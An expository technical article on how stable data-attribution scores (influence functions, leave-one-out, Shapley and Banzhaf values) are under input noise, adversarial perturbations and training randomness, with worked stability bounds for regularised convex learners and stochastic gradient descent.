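# Stability of Data-Attribution Scores: Lipschitz Bounds, Input Noise and Adversarial Perturbations

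## What attribution scores measure and what can disturb them

Data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect the behaviour of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model and its training data and returns an attribution score for each example, which measures how much that example contributed to the model's output on one test input or to its overall performance. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled data and the training examples behind a surprising prediction. A score is stable if small changes to the data move it only a little.

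Instability matters most when attribution scores determine payments. In *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) describe a market they were building with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients submit part of their medical records, analysts pay to train a model on them, and the market has to divide the payment among the patients. The music industry is also moving towards payments based on attribution. In July 2026 the Canadian rights society SOCAN recognised the company Musical AI as an approved partner for estimating how much of an AI-generated track traces back to particular recordings and compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Canada’s SOCAN names Musical AI as its attribution partner*.

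Current attribution scores may not be precise enough to set royalties. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, fine-tuned an open music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different catalogue each time, to measure each catalogue's actual contribution. They compared these measurements with scores from two scalable attribution methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK. Under either method, at most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for a royalty to serve the parties better than a fixed fee. The study concerns estimation error, not changes to the data, but either would make an artist's royalty income vary for no good reason.

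### The scores

Take a training set of n examples. For any subset S of it, the utility U(S) is the performance of the model trained on S, usually its accuracy on held-out validation examples. The leave-one-out score of example i is the utility lost by removing it:

leave-one-out(i) = U(all n examples) − U(all except i)

Computing this for every example takes n retrainings, which is too expensive for a large network. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, therefore borrowed a shortcut from robust statistics. An influence function is a first-order estimate of how a test loss would change if one training example were given slightly more weight:

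influence(train, test) = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train)

Here ℓ is the loss, the error that training minimises. The gradient ∇ℓ(train) lists how fast the loss on the scored training example rises as each model parameter increases, and ∇ℓ(test) does the same for the test example. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, so the whole product is a single number. H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product −H⁻¹∇ℓ(train) is the shift in the parameters per unit of extra weight on the training example, and multiplying by ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ converts that shift into a change in test loss. If the result is positive, extra weight on the example would raise the test loss, so the example is harmful. Removing an example changes its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −1/n times the influence.

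Much of the instability in attribution scores comes from H⁻¹. A single example can move the parameters a long way in directions where the training loss is almost flat, because the other examples constrain them little there. In a direction with curvature 0.001, H⁻¹ multiplies the gradient by 1,000. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which has only one lowest point. For logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining for the 500 examples with the largest influence. Deep networks violate the assumption, and their Hessians can even have negative curvature. Koh and Liang also compared predictions with retraining for a convolutional network, but they restarted from the parameters already reached, so the comparison omits the variation between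 full training runs.

Leave-one-out and influence scores describe what an example adds to a training set that is otherwise complete. If two examples are near-duplicates, removing either one changes little and both score close to zero. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by averaging over smaller training sets as well. Write Aₖ for the average of U(S with i) − U(S) over all subsets S of k other examples. Then:

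Shapley(i) = (A₀ + A₁ + … + Aₙ₋₁) / n

Every subset size gets equal weight. The Banzhaf value, which Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, proposed for data valuation, gives equal weight to every subset instead:

Banzhaf(i) = the sum of U(S with i) − U(S) over all subsets S of the other examples, divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹

Most subsets of a large set contain about half of it, so the Banzhaf value mainly reflects what an example adds to a half-sized training set. Shapley values add up to the utility of the full training set, which is useful for dividing a fixed sum of money. Banzhaf values need not add up to that total, so a payer would have to rescale them.

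Suppose a training set has three examples, and example i raises accuracy by 0.50 when added to an empty set, by 0.20 when added to either of the other examples alone, and by 0.02 when added to both. Its leave-one-out score is 0.02, its Shapley value is (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.02)/3 = 0.24, and its Banzhaf value is (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.02)/4 = 0.23. If the measured accuracy of the model trained on all three examples is 0.03 too low, the leave-one-out score changes sign, to −0.01, while the Shapley value falls only to 0.23 and the Banzhaf value to about 0.22.

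### Where a perturbation can enter

That last error was in the measured utility. A perturbation can also occur in the test or validation input, the scored training example, or the rest of the training data, and each of these affects different parts of the formulas.

Recompressing a test photograph does not change the trained model, so only ∇ℓ(test) changes in the influence formula. For Shapley and Banzhaf values, the equivalent is changing the validation examples, which alters the utility of every subset.

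A change to the scored training example affects more quantities, because the model learns from that example. It changes the example's gradient, the trained parameters and the Hessian. Koh and Liang estimate that replacing the original with an altered copy shifts the parameters by −(1/n)H⁻¹(∇ℓ(altered) − ∇ℓ(original)). In a large dataset, the factor 1/n keeps this shift small unless H⁻¹ is large enough to offset it.

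An example's score can change when the rest of the training data changes, even if the example itself does not. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) point out that a record's Shapley value in a seller's dataset may differ widely from its value in a buyer's, even if both datasets come from similar sources. They propose averaging the Shapley value over many datasets drawn from the same distribution, so that the result no longer depends on a single draw.

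Measured utility can change even when the data stays the same. Neural networks train on randomly ordered batches, so two runs on the same examples end with different accuracies. Wang and Jia computed scores for images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. They compared the runs using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was about 0.001 for leave-one-out scores, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. On that evidence, if data providers were paid by their leave-one-out or Shapley ranking, the random seed would largely determine their payments.

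Each guarantee covers only some of these routes. Ghorbani and colleagues bound the change in their averaged value when the scored example changes or when the distribution behind the other data shifts, but they assume utility is exact. Wang and Jia keep the data fixed and ask how large an error in utility can be before the ranking changes. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, let the training distribution shift but keep the test input and the scored example fixed. None of these guarantees directly covers altered test images.

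### Lipschitz constants and the choice of distance

Most of these guarantees use a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input. The function f(x) = 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, so changing x by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3. If an attribution score has Lipschitz constant L and the input changes by at most ε, the score changes by at most L × ε. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same bound to a classifier's outputs to prove that no input change of size ε or less can alter the predicted label.

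A global Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs, while a local one holds only near a given input and can be much smaller. For f(x) = x² on the range from 0 to 10, the global constant is 20, but the local constant between 0.9 and 1.1 is only 2.2. For one MNIST classifier, *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) reports a global constant of 14.38, which guarantees that input changes up to 0.0277 won't alter the label. That radius is 53% smaller than the one from the local constant. However, computing a local constant exactly for a neural network is NP-complete, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes, so practitioners use upper bounds or estimates. These results concern predictions. Influence scores are harder to bound because they also depend on gradients and on H⁻¹.

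A Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures the change in the input. One can compare two images pixel by pixel or compare the features that a network computes from them, and images that are nearly identical in pixels can be far apart in features. Li and colleagues compared two ways of measuring distance between features for TRAK, a relative of the influence function that replaces the Hessian with a covariance matrix of the network's gradient features. They used a ResNet-18 image classifier in which they trained only the final layer. With Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant was about 7.71 × 10⁷. With a distance that gives more weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary, it was about 1.01 × 10⁶, some 76 times smaller.

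Part of that drop is a change of units. Each constant multiplies an ε measured in its own distance, and an ε of 0.01 allows different changes under the two distances. Both distances also compare features, so neither constant bounds the effect of a pixel change without a separate bound on how far that change can move the features.

The stability of a learning algorithm can also be defined in terms of distance. Ghorbani and colleagues call a utility Lipschitz stable if replacing one example with another changes the utility by at most a constant times the distance between the two examples. The constant may depend on the size of the training set. If the distance between any two different examples is set to 1, the condition puts the same limit on the effect of every replacement. This is similar to uniform stability, which limits how much removing any one example can change the trained model's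 loss on any input.

The usual measure of change to a whole dataset is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that data must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Moving one example in a thousand by 10 units gives a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.01, and so does moving all thousand by 0.01 each. A guarantee stated in this distance therefore has to cover one badly corrupted record as well as slight noise in every record. The guarantee also depends on how the distance between individual examples is defined, since the Wasserstein distance is calculated from it.

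### Random noise and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, in a direction chosen to alter the model's output as much as possible. Random noise of the same size usually has a much smaller effect. Suppose a score responds linearly to small changes in an image, with slope vector w. An attacker who moves the image a distance ε along w changes the score by ε times the length of w. A random step of the same length is mostly in directions that do not affect the score, and typically changes it by only about 1/√d as much, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. A score could therefore appear steady in a noise test on such images even though a chosen change of the same size would move it about 55 times further.

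The same reasoning applies to training data. Koh and Liang differentiate the test loss with respect to the pixels of a training image to find the direction in which a small edit to that image most harms a chosen prediction. They use this direction to build altered training images that look identical to the originals but flip a network's predictions on test images.

Worst-case analysis is also appealing when nobody is attacking. Wang and Jia prefer it because the distribution of training noise is hard to describe, and they ran into serious technical obstacles even for one-dimensional linear regression with a random starting point. Worst-case guarantees are pessimistic because they must allow for changes that ordinary noise will almost never produce. But when payments depend on the scores, participants have a motive to find those changes. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning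 Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows that one participant in joint training can inflate its own score without harming the model's accuracy.

### Scores, rankings and the top few

Which changes to the scores matter depends on how the scores are used. Setting royalties requires the values themselves. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of a dataset requires only the ranking, so multiplying every score by 100 would make no difference. Someone explaining a single prediction may look at only the five highest-scoring examples.

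Either can change without the other. In the three-example case above, the error in the full model's accuracy lowers every leave-one-out score by 0.03, so the signs may change but the ranking does not. An equal error in the accuracy of the model trained without example i would move only i's score and could change the ranking.

Evaluations of attribution methods usually report rank correlation, which hides differences in the scores themselves. In the music experiment, EKFAC and D-TRAK had similar rank correlations with the measured contributions, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about a thousand and had opposite signs for several artists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that methods that look equivalent by rank would lead to materially different contracts. However, two methods can have similar correlations with the measured contributions and still rank the artists differently,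 especially when both correlations are low.

Rank correlation can also hide changes at the top. If the five highest-ranked of 1,000 training examples swap places with the next five, keeping the order within each group, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.999998, but the two top-five lists have no example in common. The correlation can also fall while the top-ranked examples stay the same. In a sample of 1,000 MNIST images, Jia and colleagues found that most Shapley values clustered around the mean and only a few stood out, so a small disturbance could reorder the middle of the ranking without changing the top. In Wang and Jia's CIFAR-10 experiments, however, the top was unstable for both leave-one-out and Shapley values. At every cut-off they chose up to the top half, fewer than 10% of the images that belonged above the cut-off stayed there in all five runs.

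## Checking whether the learning algorithm is stable

Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores all come from comparing models trained on nearly the same data. How much those models can differ depends on the learning algorithm. If removing one example can barely change the trained model, no example can have a large leave-one-out score.

### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, used uniform stability to explain why some algorithms perform about as well on new data as on their training data. An algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every training set of n examples, every example i in it and every test example z,

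|loss on z after training on all n − loss on z after training on all except i| ≤ β

They call an algorithm stable when β shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The limit has to hold for every combination of training set, deletion and test example, and some sensible algorithms don't meet this requirement. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by a vote of its k closest training examples. Deleting one training example can change the label of inputs very close to it, so the classifier's uniform stability is no better than the trivial limit. On average over random training sets and test examples, however, its error changes by at most (4/n)√(k/2π), which is about 0.0036 for five neighbours and 1,000 examples.

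Uniform stability limits leave-one-out scores. If utility is a constant minus the average validation loss, the leave-one-out score is an average of differences like the one above, so it lies between −β and β. This holds for every training set, including a perturbed one, so no change to the data can move a score by more than 2β. Within that range, a perturbation could still reverse the sign of every score.

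### Why regularised convex learners are stable

Bousquet and Elisseeff's main examples are algorithms that minimise a convex training loss plus a penalty on large parameters. The proof is short for a linear model, whose prediction is the product w·x of a parameter vector w and an input x. Assume that every input has length at most κ, and that changing a prediction by one unit changes the loss by at most σ. The algorithm minimises

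F(w) = (1/n) × (sum of the losses on the n examples) + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let F⁻ be the same function without the loss on example i, still divided by n. (Retraining on n − 1 examples would divide by n − 1, which is equivalent to a very small change in λ.) Let w minimise F, let w⁻ minimise F⁻, and let d be the distance between them.

1. The penalty makes both functions curve upwards in every direction, so moving a distance d from the minimum costs at least λd². Hence F(w⁻) − F(w) ≥ λd² and F⁻(w) − F⁻(w⁻) ≥ λd².
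2. Add the two inequalities. F and F⁻ differ only in the loss on example i, so everything else cancels and 2λd² ≤ (1/n) × (loss of w⁻ on i − loss of w on i).
3. Predictions differ by at most κd, so the losses in step 2 differ by at most σκd. That gives 2λd² ≤ σκd/n, or d ≤ σκ/(2λn).
4. On any test example, the loss therefore changes by at most σκd ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn).

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove this limit, which has order 1/(λn). With σ = κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, no leave-one-out score can exceed 0.005 in size. With λ = 0.0001, the limit is 0.5, which is too loose to be useful if the loss ranges from 0 to 1. Engineers often reduce the penalty weight λ as the dataset grows, and if they reduce it in proportion to 1/n, the limit does not shrink.

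The argument fails at step 1 for deep networks. Engineers add the same penalty, called weight decay, to a network's loss, but the loss can have negative curvature that outweighs the penalty's. Moving away from a minimum may then not increase the penalized loss, and d can be large.

Step 4 also concerns loss, whereas many attribution studies measure utility as accuracy. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if each prediction counts only as right or wrong, β is 0 when no deletion ever changes a prediction and 1 otherwise. A limit on the change in accuracy therefore has to come from the model's numerical outputs. In the example with λ = 0.01, deleting one training example moves any output by at most 0.005, so only validation examples whose outputs lie that close to the decision boundary can switch label. If 3% of validation examples lie that close, a leave-one-out score based on accuracy could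 be as large as 0.03, six times the limit for loss.

### Deletion, replacement and Lipschitz stability

Shapley and Banzhaf values also use models trained on subsets, so they need a condition on utility at every subset size. Ghorbani and colleagues call a utility deletion stable if adding one example to any k − 1 others changes the utility by at most β(k), where β(k) may shrink as k grows. Replacement stability limits the effect of swapping one example for another. A swap is a deletion followed by an addition, so under deletion stability it changes the utility by at most 2β(k).

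Neither condition accounts for how similar two examples are. If the deletion limit is 0.001, two photographs that differ in a single pixel could have leave-one-out scores of 0.001 and −0.001, the largest gap the limit allows between any two photographs. Replacement stability allows utility to change as much when a photograph is swapped for a near-identical one as when a photograph of a cat is swapped for one of a lorry. The conditions suit the problem they were made for, since Bousquet and Elisseeff concentrate on the randomness in which examples are chosen for the training set, though they also mention measurement noise in the examples.

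Lipschitz stability is stricter because the allowed change, β(k) × distance, shrinks to zero as the two examples become identical. If the two photographs are 0.01 apart and β(k) is 0.002, swapping one for the other can change utility by at most 0.00002. Ghorbani and colleagues use this condition to prove that similar examples receive similar Shapley values on average over random datasets.

They also state that regularised convex learners are Lipschitz stable, with a constant proportional to 1/(λk). Their distance is infinite between examples with different labels, so the result does not cover labelling errors. Their proof also needs the slope of the loss to change gradually, an assumption they leave out. Without it, the result can fail for absolute error, whose slope jumps where the prediction equals the label. Suppose a model has a single weight, λ = 1 and 100 training examples, of which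 99 together favour a weight of 0.5. The last example has input 0.01 and label 0.005, which a weight of 0.5 fits exactly. If that input rises by 0.000001, the best weight falls by about 0.00005, which is 50 times the change in the input. The stated result allows a ratio of only 0.02. Deletion stability still holds here, since removing the example moves the weight very little. With squared or logistic loss on bounded data, Lipschitz stability also holds, though with a larger constant than the paper gives.

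### Shapley values under a stable learner

Jia and colleagues expected the training examples of a stable learner to have similar Shapley values, and proved a limit on the difference. Suppose an algorithm has uniform stability C/k on every training set of size k, and utility is a constant minus the average test loss. Then for any two of N examples,

|Shapley(i) − Shapley(j)| ≤ 2C(1 + log(N − 1))/(N − 1)

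The proof compares what i and j would each add to the same subset. For a subset of k other examples, swapping i for j changes utility by at most 2C/(k + 1). The difference between their Shapley values is the average change for each subset size k, summed from k = 0 to N − 2 and divided by N − 1. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) is at most 1 + log(N − 1), the difference is at most 2C(1 + log(N − 1))/(N − 1).

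The difference and the values themselves both go to zero as N grows, so the shrinking difference alone does not support Jia and colleagues' conclusion that values tend towards uniformity. With C = 1, N = 1,000 and a total utility of 1, the limit is 0.0158 and the average value is 0.001, so the theorem allows two examples to differ by nearly 16 times the average. With a million examples, it allows about 30 times the average. C is also often far above 1. For the regularised learner with σ = κ = 1 and λ = 0.01, the derivation gives C = 50, which raises the limit for 1,000 examples to 0.79, most of the total utility.

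Relative differences between values can persist however large the dataset becomes. Ghorbani and colleagues calculate the exact average Shapley value for the task of estimating a distribution's mean, where utility falls as the squared error of the estimate rises. Examples close to the true mean are worth more than distant ones. All the values shrink in proportion to 1/N, so the ratios between them stabilize, and an example exactly at the mean stays worth more than twice the average. If the data are bounded, this estimator meets the theorem's stability condition, but people dividing a payment in proportion to these values would still receive substantially unequal shares.

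The gap matters because Jia and colleagues propose a shortcut based on the theorem, which is to skip the calculation and pay everyone an equal share if the limit is small enough. They measure the shortcut's error as the length of the vector of payment errors. For C = 1 and N = 1,000, their condition guarantees only that this error is below about 1.0, while the vector of equal payments has a length of 0.032.

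They also tested the prediction on a dataset of diabetes patients with ridge regression, which is linear regression with squared loss and the penalty λ‖w‖². They plotted the variance of the Shapley values at different settings of λ. As λ rose, the variance first fell, as the theory predicts, and then rose again. They attribute the later rise to σ, which for squared loss grows with the model's errors. While the model still fits well, a larger λ makes it more stable. Once the penalty is strong enough to worsen the fit, the errors grow, and the increase in σ outweighs the stabilizing effect of λ.

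The experiment supports the link between stability and the spread of the values. It is weaker evidence that the values are nearly equal, because variance measures absolute spread, and a stronger penalty also changes the total utility divided among them. The variance could fall because the values are becoming more equal or because they are all getting smaller.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Engineers rarely train a network to an exact minimum. They use stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly draws a training example or a small batch and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that reduces its loss. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) bounds the stability of this procedure by comparing two training runs on datasets that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same parameters and draw examples in the same order.

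With probability 1/n, a step draws the example that differs. If no gradient is longer than L, the distance between the two sets of parameters then grows by at most 2L times the step size. At all other steps the runs use the same example, and the shape of the loss determines what happens. If the loss is convex with curvature at most s, a step size of 2/s or less never moves the runs further apart. The limit on uniform stability is then

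(2L²/n) × (sum of all the step sizes)

Unlike the 1/(λn) result, this bound grows as training continues. With L = 1, a constant step size of 0.01 and 100 passes through the data, the bound is 2 however large the dataset is, because a larger dataset also means more steps. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1, so a bound of 2 is uninformative. With a strongly convex loss, such as one with the penalty λ‖w‖², the algorithm stays stable however long it trains, because steps on shared examples bring the runs closer together.

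Without convexity, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by as much as 1 + (step size × s). Growth of just 1% per step turns into a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. Hardt and colleagues get around this by noting that the runs remain identical until they first draw the example that differs, which usually takes a long time. If the step size shrinks quickly enough, later steps are too small to separate the runs very far. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) gives the resulting limit for T steps, with a step size of at most c/t at step t. Writing q for sc/(sc + 1), it is

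(2cL²)^(1−q) × T^q / (q(n − 1))

With 50,000 examples, 100 passes at one example per step, and c = L = 1, the limit is 0.13 if the curvature s is at most 1. If s is 100, the limit is 87, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. The step size would also have to fall to 0.0000002 by the end of training, far below the values normally used.

A curvature of 100 is not extreme for a deep network. *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD* (2022) cites evidence that during gradient descent a network's greatest curvature hovers just above 2 divided by the step size, or just above 100 for a step size of 0.02. Above that threshold, a step can push two runs apart even if the loss is convex. The paper concludes that a fixed limit on curvature, which all the stability results for non-convex stochastic gradient descent assume, cannot describe deep networks at any reasonable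 step size.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. This makes the slope of the loss jump, so its curvature has no well-defined limit. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) proves that such jumps can make the gradient descent algorithm itself less stable, even when the loss is convex, so a better proof could not remove the instability.

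Recent work has extended the theory, but not to ordinary deep-network training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) covers momentum, a standard addition that carries over part of each previous step. Its results apply to smooth convex losses and measure stability on average rather than in the worst case. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) uses uniform stability to derive bounds for deep networks, but for a training method that rescales each step using an estimate of the curvature.

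Another approach is to ignore the training steps and study the network they produce. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, but Bousquet and Elisseeff argue that a uniformly stable algorithm must make a significant number of training errors. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) examines when networks that fit the data perfectly with the smallest possible weights can still be stable. Containing a smaller stable network is not enough, because later layers can destroy the stability unless the layer right after the smaller network has low rank. A low-rank layer passes on only a few independent combinations of its inputs. Training a network in the usual way does not guarantee the smallest possible weights or a low-rank layer in the right place.

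Even if all these assumptions held, Hardt and colleagues' result would not limit the difference between two runs with different seeds. They define uniform stability by averaging the loss over the randomness in training, and their proof compares two runs that use the same random choices. In Wang and Jia's CIFAR-10 experiment, changing only the seed made leave-one-out rankings almost unrelated.

### When training has no unique minimum

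The derivation for regularised learners compares the minima before and after a deletion. A deep network can have infinitely many minima that fit the data equally well, so there may be no single pair to compare. *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ban, 2025) instead analyses how far the whole set of solutions moves when the training inputs change and the labels stay the same.

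Their toy example is a network with two weights that predicts w₁w₂x. It fits inputs 1 and 2 with labels 2 and 4 perfectly whenever w₁w₂ = 2, so the solutions form a curve. Reducing the inputs to 0.8 and 1.6 moves the curve to w₁w₂ = 2.5. If training originally ended at (1, 2), the nearest new solution is only about 0.2 away.

Wang and colleagues call a solution set Lipschitz-like if, near the original solution and data, the distance from each new solution to some old one is at most a constant times the size of the data change. They prove this property layer by layer for fully connected ReLU networks with squared loss, and they give a formula for the constant, which can be large but is finite. Their method estimates new solutions without retraining and does not need an invertible Hessian. Where the Hessian is invertible, it gives the same estimate as influence functions. They also apply the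 method to a ResNet-56 image classifier on CIFAR-10.

The proof requires a matrix of second derivatives, with one row for each of the network's p parameters, to have rank p, which rules out many large networks. If the network fits all n training examples perfectly, every column of that matrix is a combination of n gradients, one per example, so its rank is at most n. The condition therefore fails whenever a perfectly fitted network has more parameters than training examples. The toy example also fails it, because its two gradients point in the same direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some networks do not meet their assumptions and report that the estimates remain reasonably accurate, but the theorem does not guarantee the estimates for those networks.

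Even where the theorem applies, it does not determine which solution retraining will find. In the toy example, retraining from a different starting point could end at (2.5, 1), about 1.8 from the original weights instead of 0.2. That makes no difference to the toy model's predictions, which depend only on the product w₁w₂. But two solutions of a deep network can fit the training data equally well and still disagree on a test image. A leave-one-out score computed from them would include that disagreement as well as the effect of the missing example.

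## Bounding the change in influence scores

A regularised convex model has only one solution, and its penalty keeps the training loss curved in every direction. For such a model, we can calculate how much a given change in the data can move an influence score. The score is the negative product of ∇ℓ(test), H⁻¹ and ∇ℓ(train), and we calculate the limit by working out how the change affects each factor.

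### A changed test input

Editing the test input changes only the ∇ℓ(test) term of the influence score. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient with respect to the input, G the length of ∇ℓ(train), and μ the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction.

1. If the test input moves by at most ε, ∇ℓ(test) moves by at most Lε.
2. Multiplying by H⁻¹ stretches a vector by at most 1/μ, so H⁻¹∇ℓ(train) has length at most G/μ.
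3. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

|change in influence| ≤ L × G × ε / μ

The bound involves no approximation. It holds for any ε, provided L is valid for every input within that distance.

For logistic regression with labels of 1 and −1, Koh and Liang give the gradient of the loss as −p·y·x, where x is the input, y is the label and p is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, every input has norm at most 1, and the parameter vector θ has norm at most 2. The penalty is (λ/2)‖θ‖² with λ = 0.01, which is half the penalty in the previous section, so the curvature is at least λ instead of 2λ. Then G is at most 1 and μ is at least 0.01. Moving the input changes the gradient directly, at a rate of at most 1, and also changes p, which adds at most ¼ × 2 = 0.5. L is therefore at most 1.5. The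 score changes by at most 1.5/0.01 = 150 times the change in the input, so an edit of size 0.01 can change it by at most 1.5.

The two rates cannot reach their maximums at the same time. Their sum is at most p + 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1.125, so a more careful calculation lowers the bound from 150 to 112.5. The bound also depends on θ having length at most 2. An engineer would have to check this on the trained model, because the penalty alone guarantees only a length below about 11.8, which would raise L to 3.9.

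A change of 1.5 is large relative to typical scores in this model, which are much lower than the upper limit of 1/0.01 = 100. Suppose the inputs have ten features, length 1 and no preferred direction, and most predictions are near 50%. Every eigenvalue of H is then about 0.035, of which 0.025 comes from the data and 0.01 from the penalty. The dot product of two random inputs is typically about 0.32 in size, so a typical score is about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.32/0.035, or 2.3. The bound allows a 1% edit to change such a score by about two-thirds.

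This bound is too pessimistic because it assumes that the model is completely wrong about the training example and that the example's gradient lies in the flattest direction. After training, we can compute H⁻¹∇ℓ(train) and use its actual length in place of G/μ. In the ten-feature case, this length is about 14 instead of 100, and L is about 1 for a prediction near 50%, so the edit can move the score by at most about 0.14, or 6% of a typical score. Similarly, the edit cannot reverse the order of two training examples if their scores differ by more than Lε times the length of H⁻¹(∇ℓ(first) − ∇ℓ(second)).

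Influence also varies widely within one model. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) calculates how far the parameters of a regularised convex model move when a single training example is deleted, for random data with roughly as many features as examples. In logistic regression, most deletions had a small or moderate effect and a few had a much larger one. The average effect fell with distance from the decision boundary. The gradient formula suggests that this is because confidently classified examples have small gradients. If the model classifies an example correctly with 99% confidence, then p = 0.01 and the gradient is at most a hundredth of the length the general bound assumes.

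In a deep network, the loss can have zero or negative curvature in some direction, in which case 1/μ is not a valid bound. ReLU units can also cause jumps in the loss gradient, which can make L infinite.

### A changed training input

An altered training input affects its own score through its gradient, the fitted parameters and the Hessian.

Editing a training example changes its own gradient. The effect of that change on the score has the same bound as the effect of editing the test input, because the training and test gradients enter the formula in the same way. An edit of size 0.01 contributes at most 1.5 to the change in the score through this gradient, and this contribution does not shrink as the dataset grows.

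The movement of the parameters does shrink. At the old solution, the gradient of the whole training objective was zero. After the alteration it is (1/n)(∇ℓ(altered) − ∇ℓ(original)), whose length is at most Lε/n. Since the objective has curvature of at least λ everywhere, the new solution lies within

Lε/(nλ) = 1.5 × 0.01/(1,000 × 0.01) = 0.0015

of the old one. Koh and Liang's formula for this shift is a first-order estimate, whereas this limit is exact. When the parameters move by 0.0015, each of the two gradients in the score changes by at most a quarter as much, and dividing by μ gives at most 0.0375 for each.

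The Hessian H changes for two reasons. Each example's contribution to it depends on the model's prediction for that example, so all 1,000 contributions change when the parameters move. For logistic regression, this changes H by at most 0.000144. Altering the input also changes that example's contribution directly, by at most 0.000007 after averaging over the dataset. The score uses the inverse of H, and inverting H can multiply these small changes by as much as 1/μ², or 10,000.

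| Effect of altering one training input by 0.01 | Largest change in its score, n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own gradient changes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The parameters move, changing both gradients | 0.075 | 0.00075 |
| The Hessian changes | 1.51 | 0.015 |

The last two effects shrink in proportion to 1/n, but with 1,000 examples the bound for the Hessian is still about as large as the bound for the example's own gradient. The ratio of the Hessian bound to the gradient bound is about 0.096/(nλ²). Reducing this ratio to 0.1 takes about 9,600 examples when λ is 0.01 and about 960,000 when λ is 0.001. Ignoring the Hessian's effect because it averages over the whole dataset could therefore cause a large error when the penalty is weak.

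The scores of the other, unperturbed training examples can change too. Only the last two effects apply to them, which limits the change to about 1.59 with 1,000 examples and 0.016 with 100,000. A similar 1/n term appears in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026), which analyses scores for corrupted training data in a linear model. The paper first proves its result for a corrupted example not used to fit the model, then shows that including the example adds an error of order 1/n.

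The bound has a factor of 1/n only because a single example moved. If all 1,000 inputs move by 0.01, the bound on the parameter shift rises from 0.0015 to 1.5, which is hardly informative for a parameter vector whose norm is at most 2.

### Wasserstein-Robust Influence Functions

The Wasserstein distance measures both cases on the same scale. It is at most 0.00001 when one input moves and at most 0.01 when all of them do. Li and colleagues use this distance for Wasserstein-Robust Influence Functions, which give each influence score in a convex model an interval meant to contain the score's value under every training distribution within distance ε of the actual data.

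They start from a sensitivity kernel S(z), the rate at which the influence score changes as a little of the training weight shifts onto an example z. Define three vectors: u = H⁻¹∇ℓ(test), v = H⁻¹∇ℓ(train), where the training example is the one being scored, and w = H⁻¹∇ℓ(z). Write H(test), H(train) and H(z) for the second-derivative matrices of the loss on a single example. The kernel is the sum of two parts:

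Hessian part = uᵀ(H(z) − H)v

gradient part = wᵀH(test)v + uᵀH(train)w

The Hessian part accounts for z's curvature entering the average. The gradient part accounts for the parameters moving to fit z better, which changes the gradients of the test example and the scored example. Li and colleagues write that earlier work left out the gradient part.

If a share m of the training weight moves from one example to another, the score changes by about m times the difference in S between them. That is at most m × distance × L_S, where L_S is the Lipschitz constant of S. Added up over all the weight that moves, m × distance is the cost that the Wasserstein distance measures. To first order, then, the score stays within

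influence ± ε × L_S

The kernel keeps the scored example and the test input fixed, so the interval leaves out the effect in the first row of the table. If the altered example is the one being scored, the change in its own gradient can shift the score by another 1.5.

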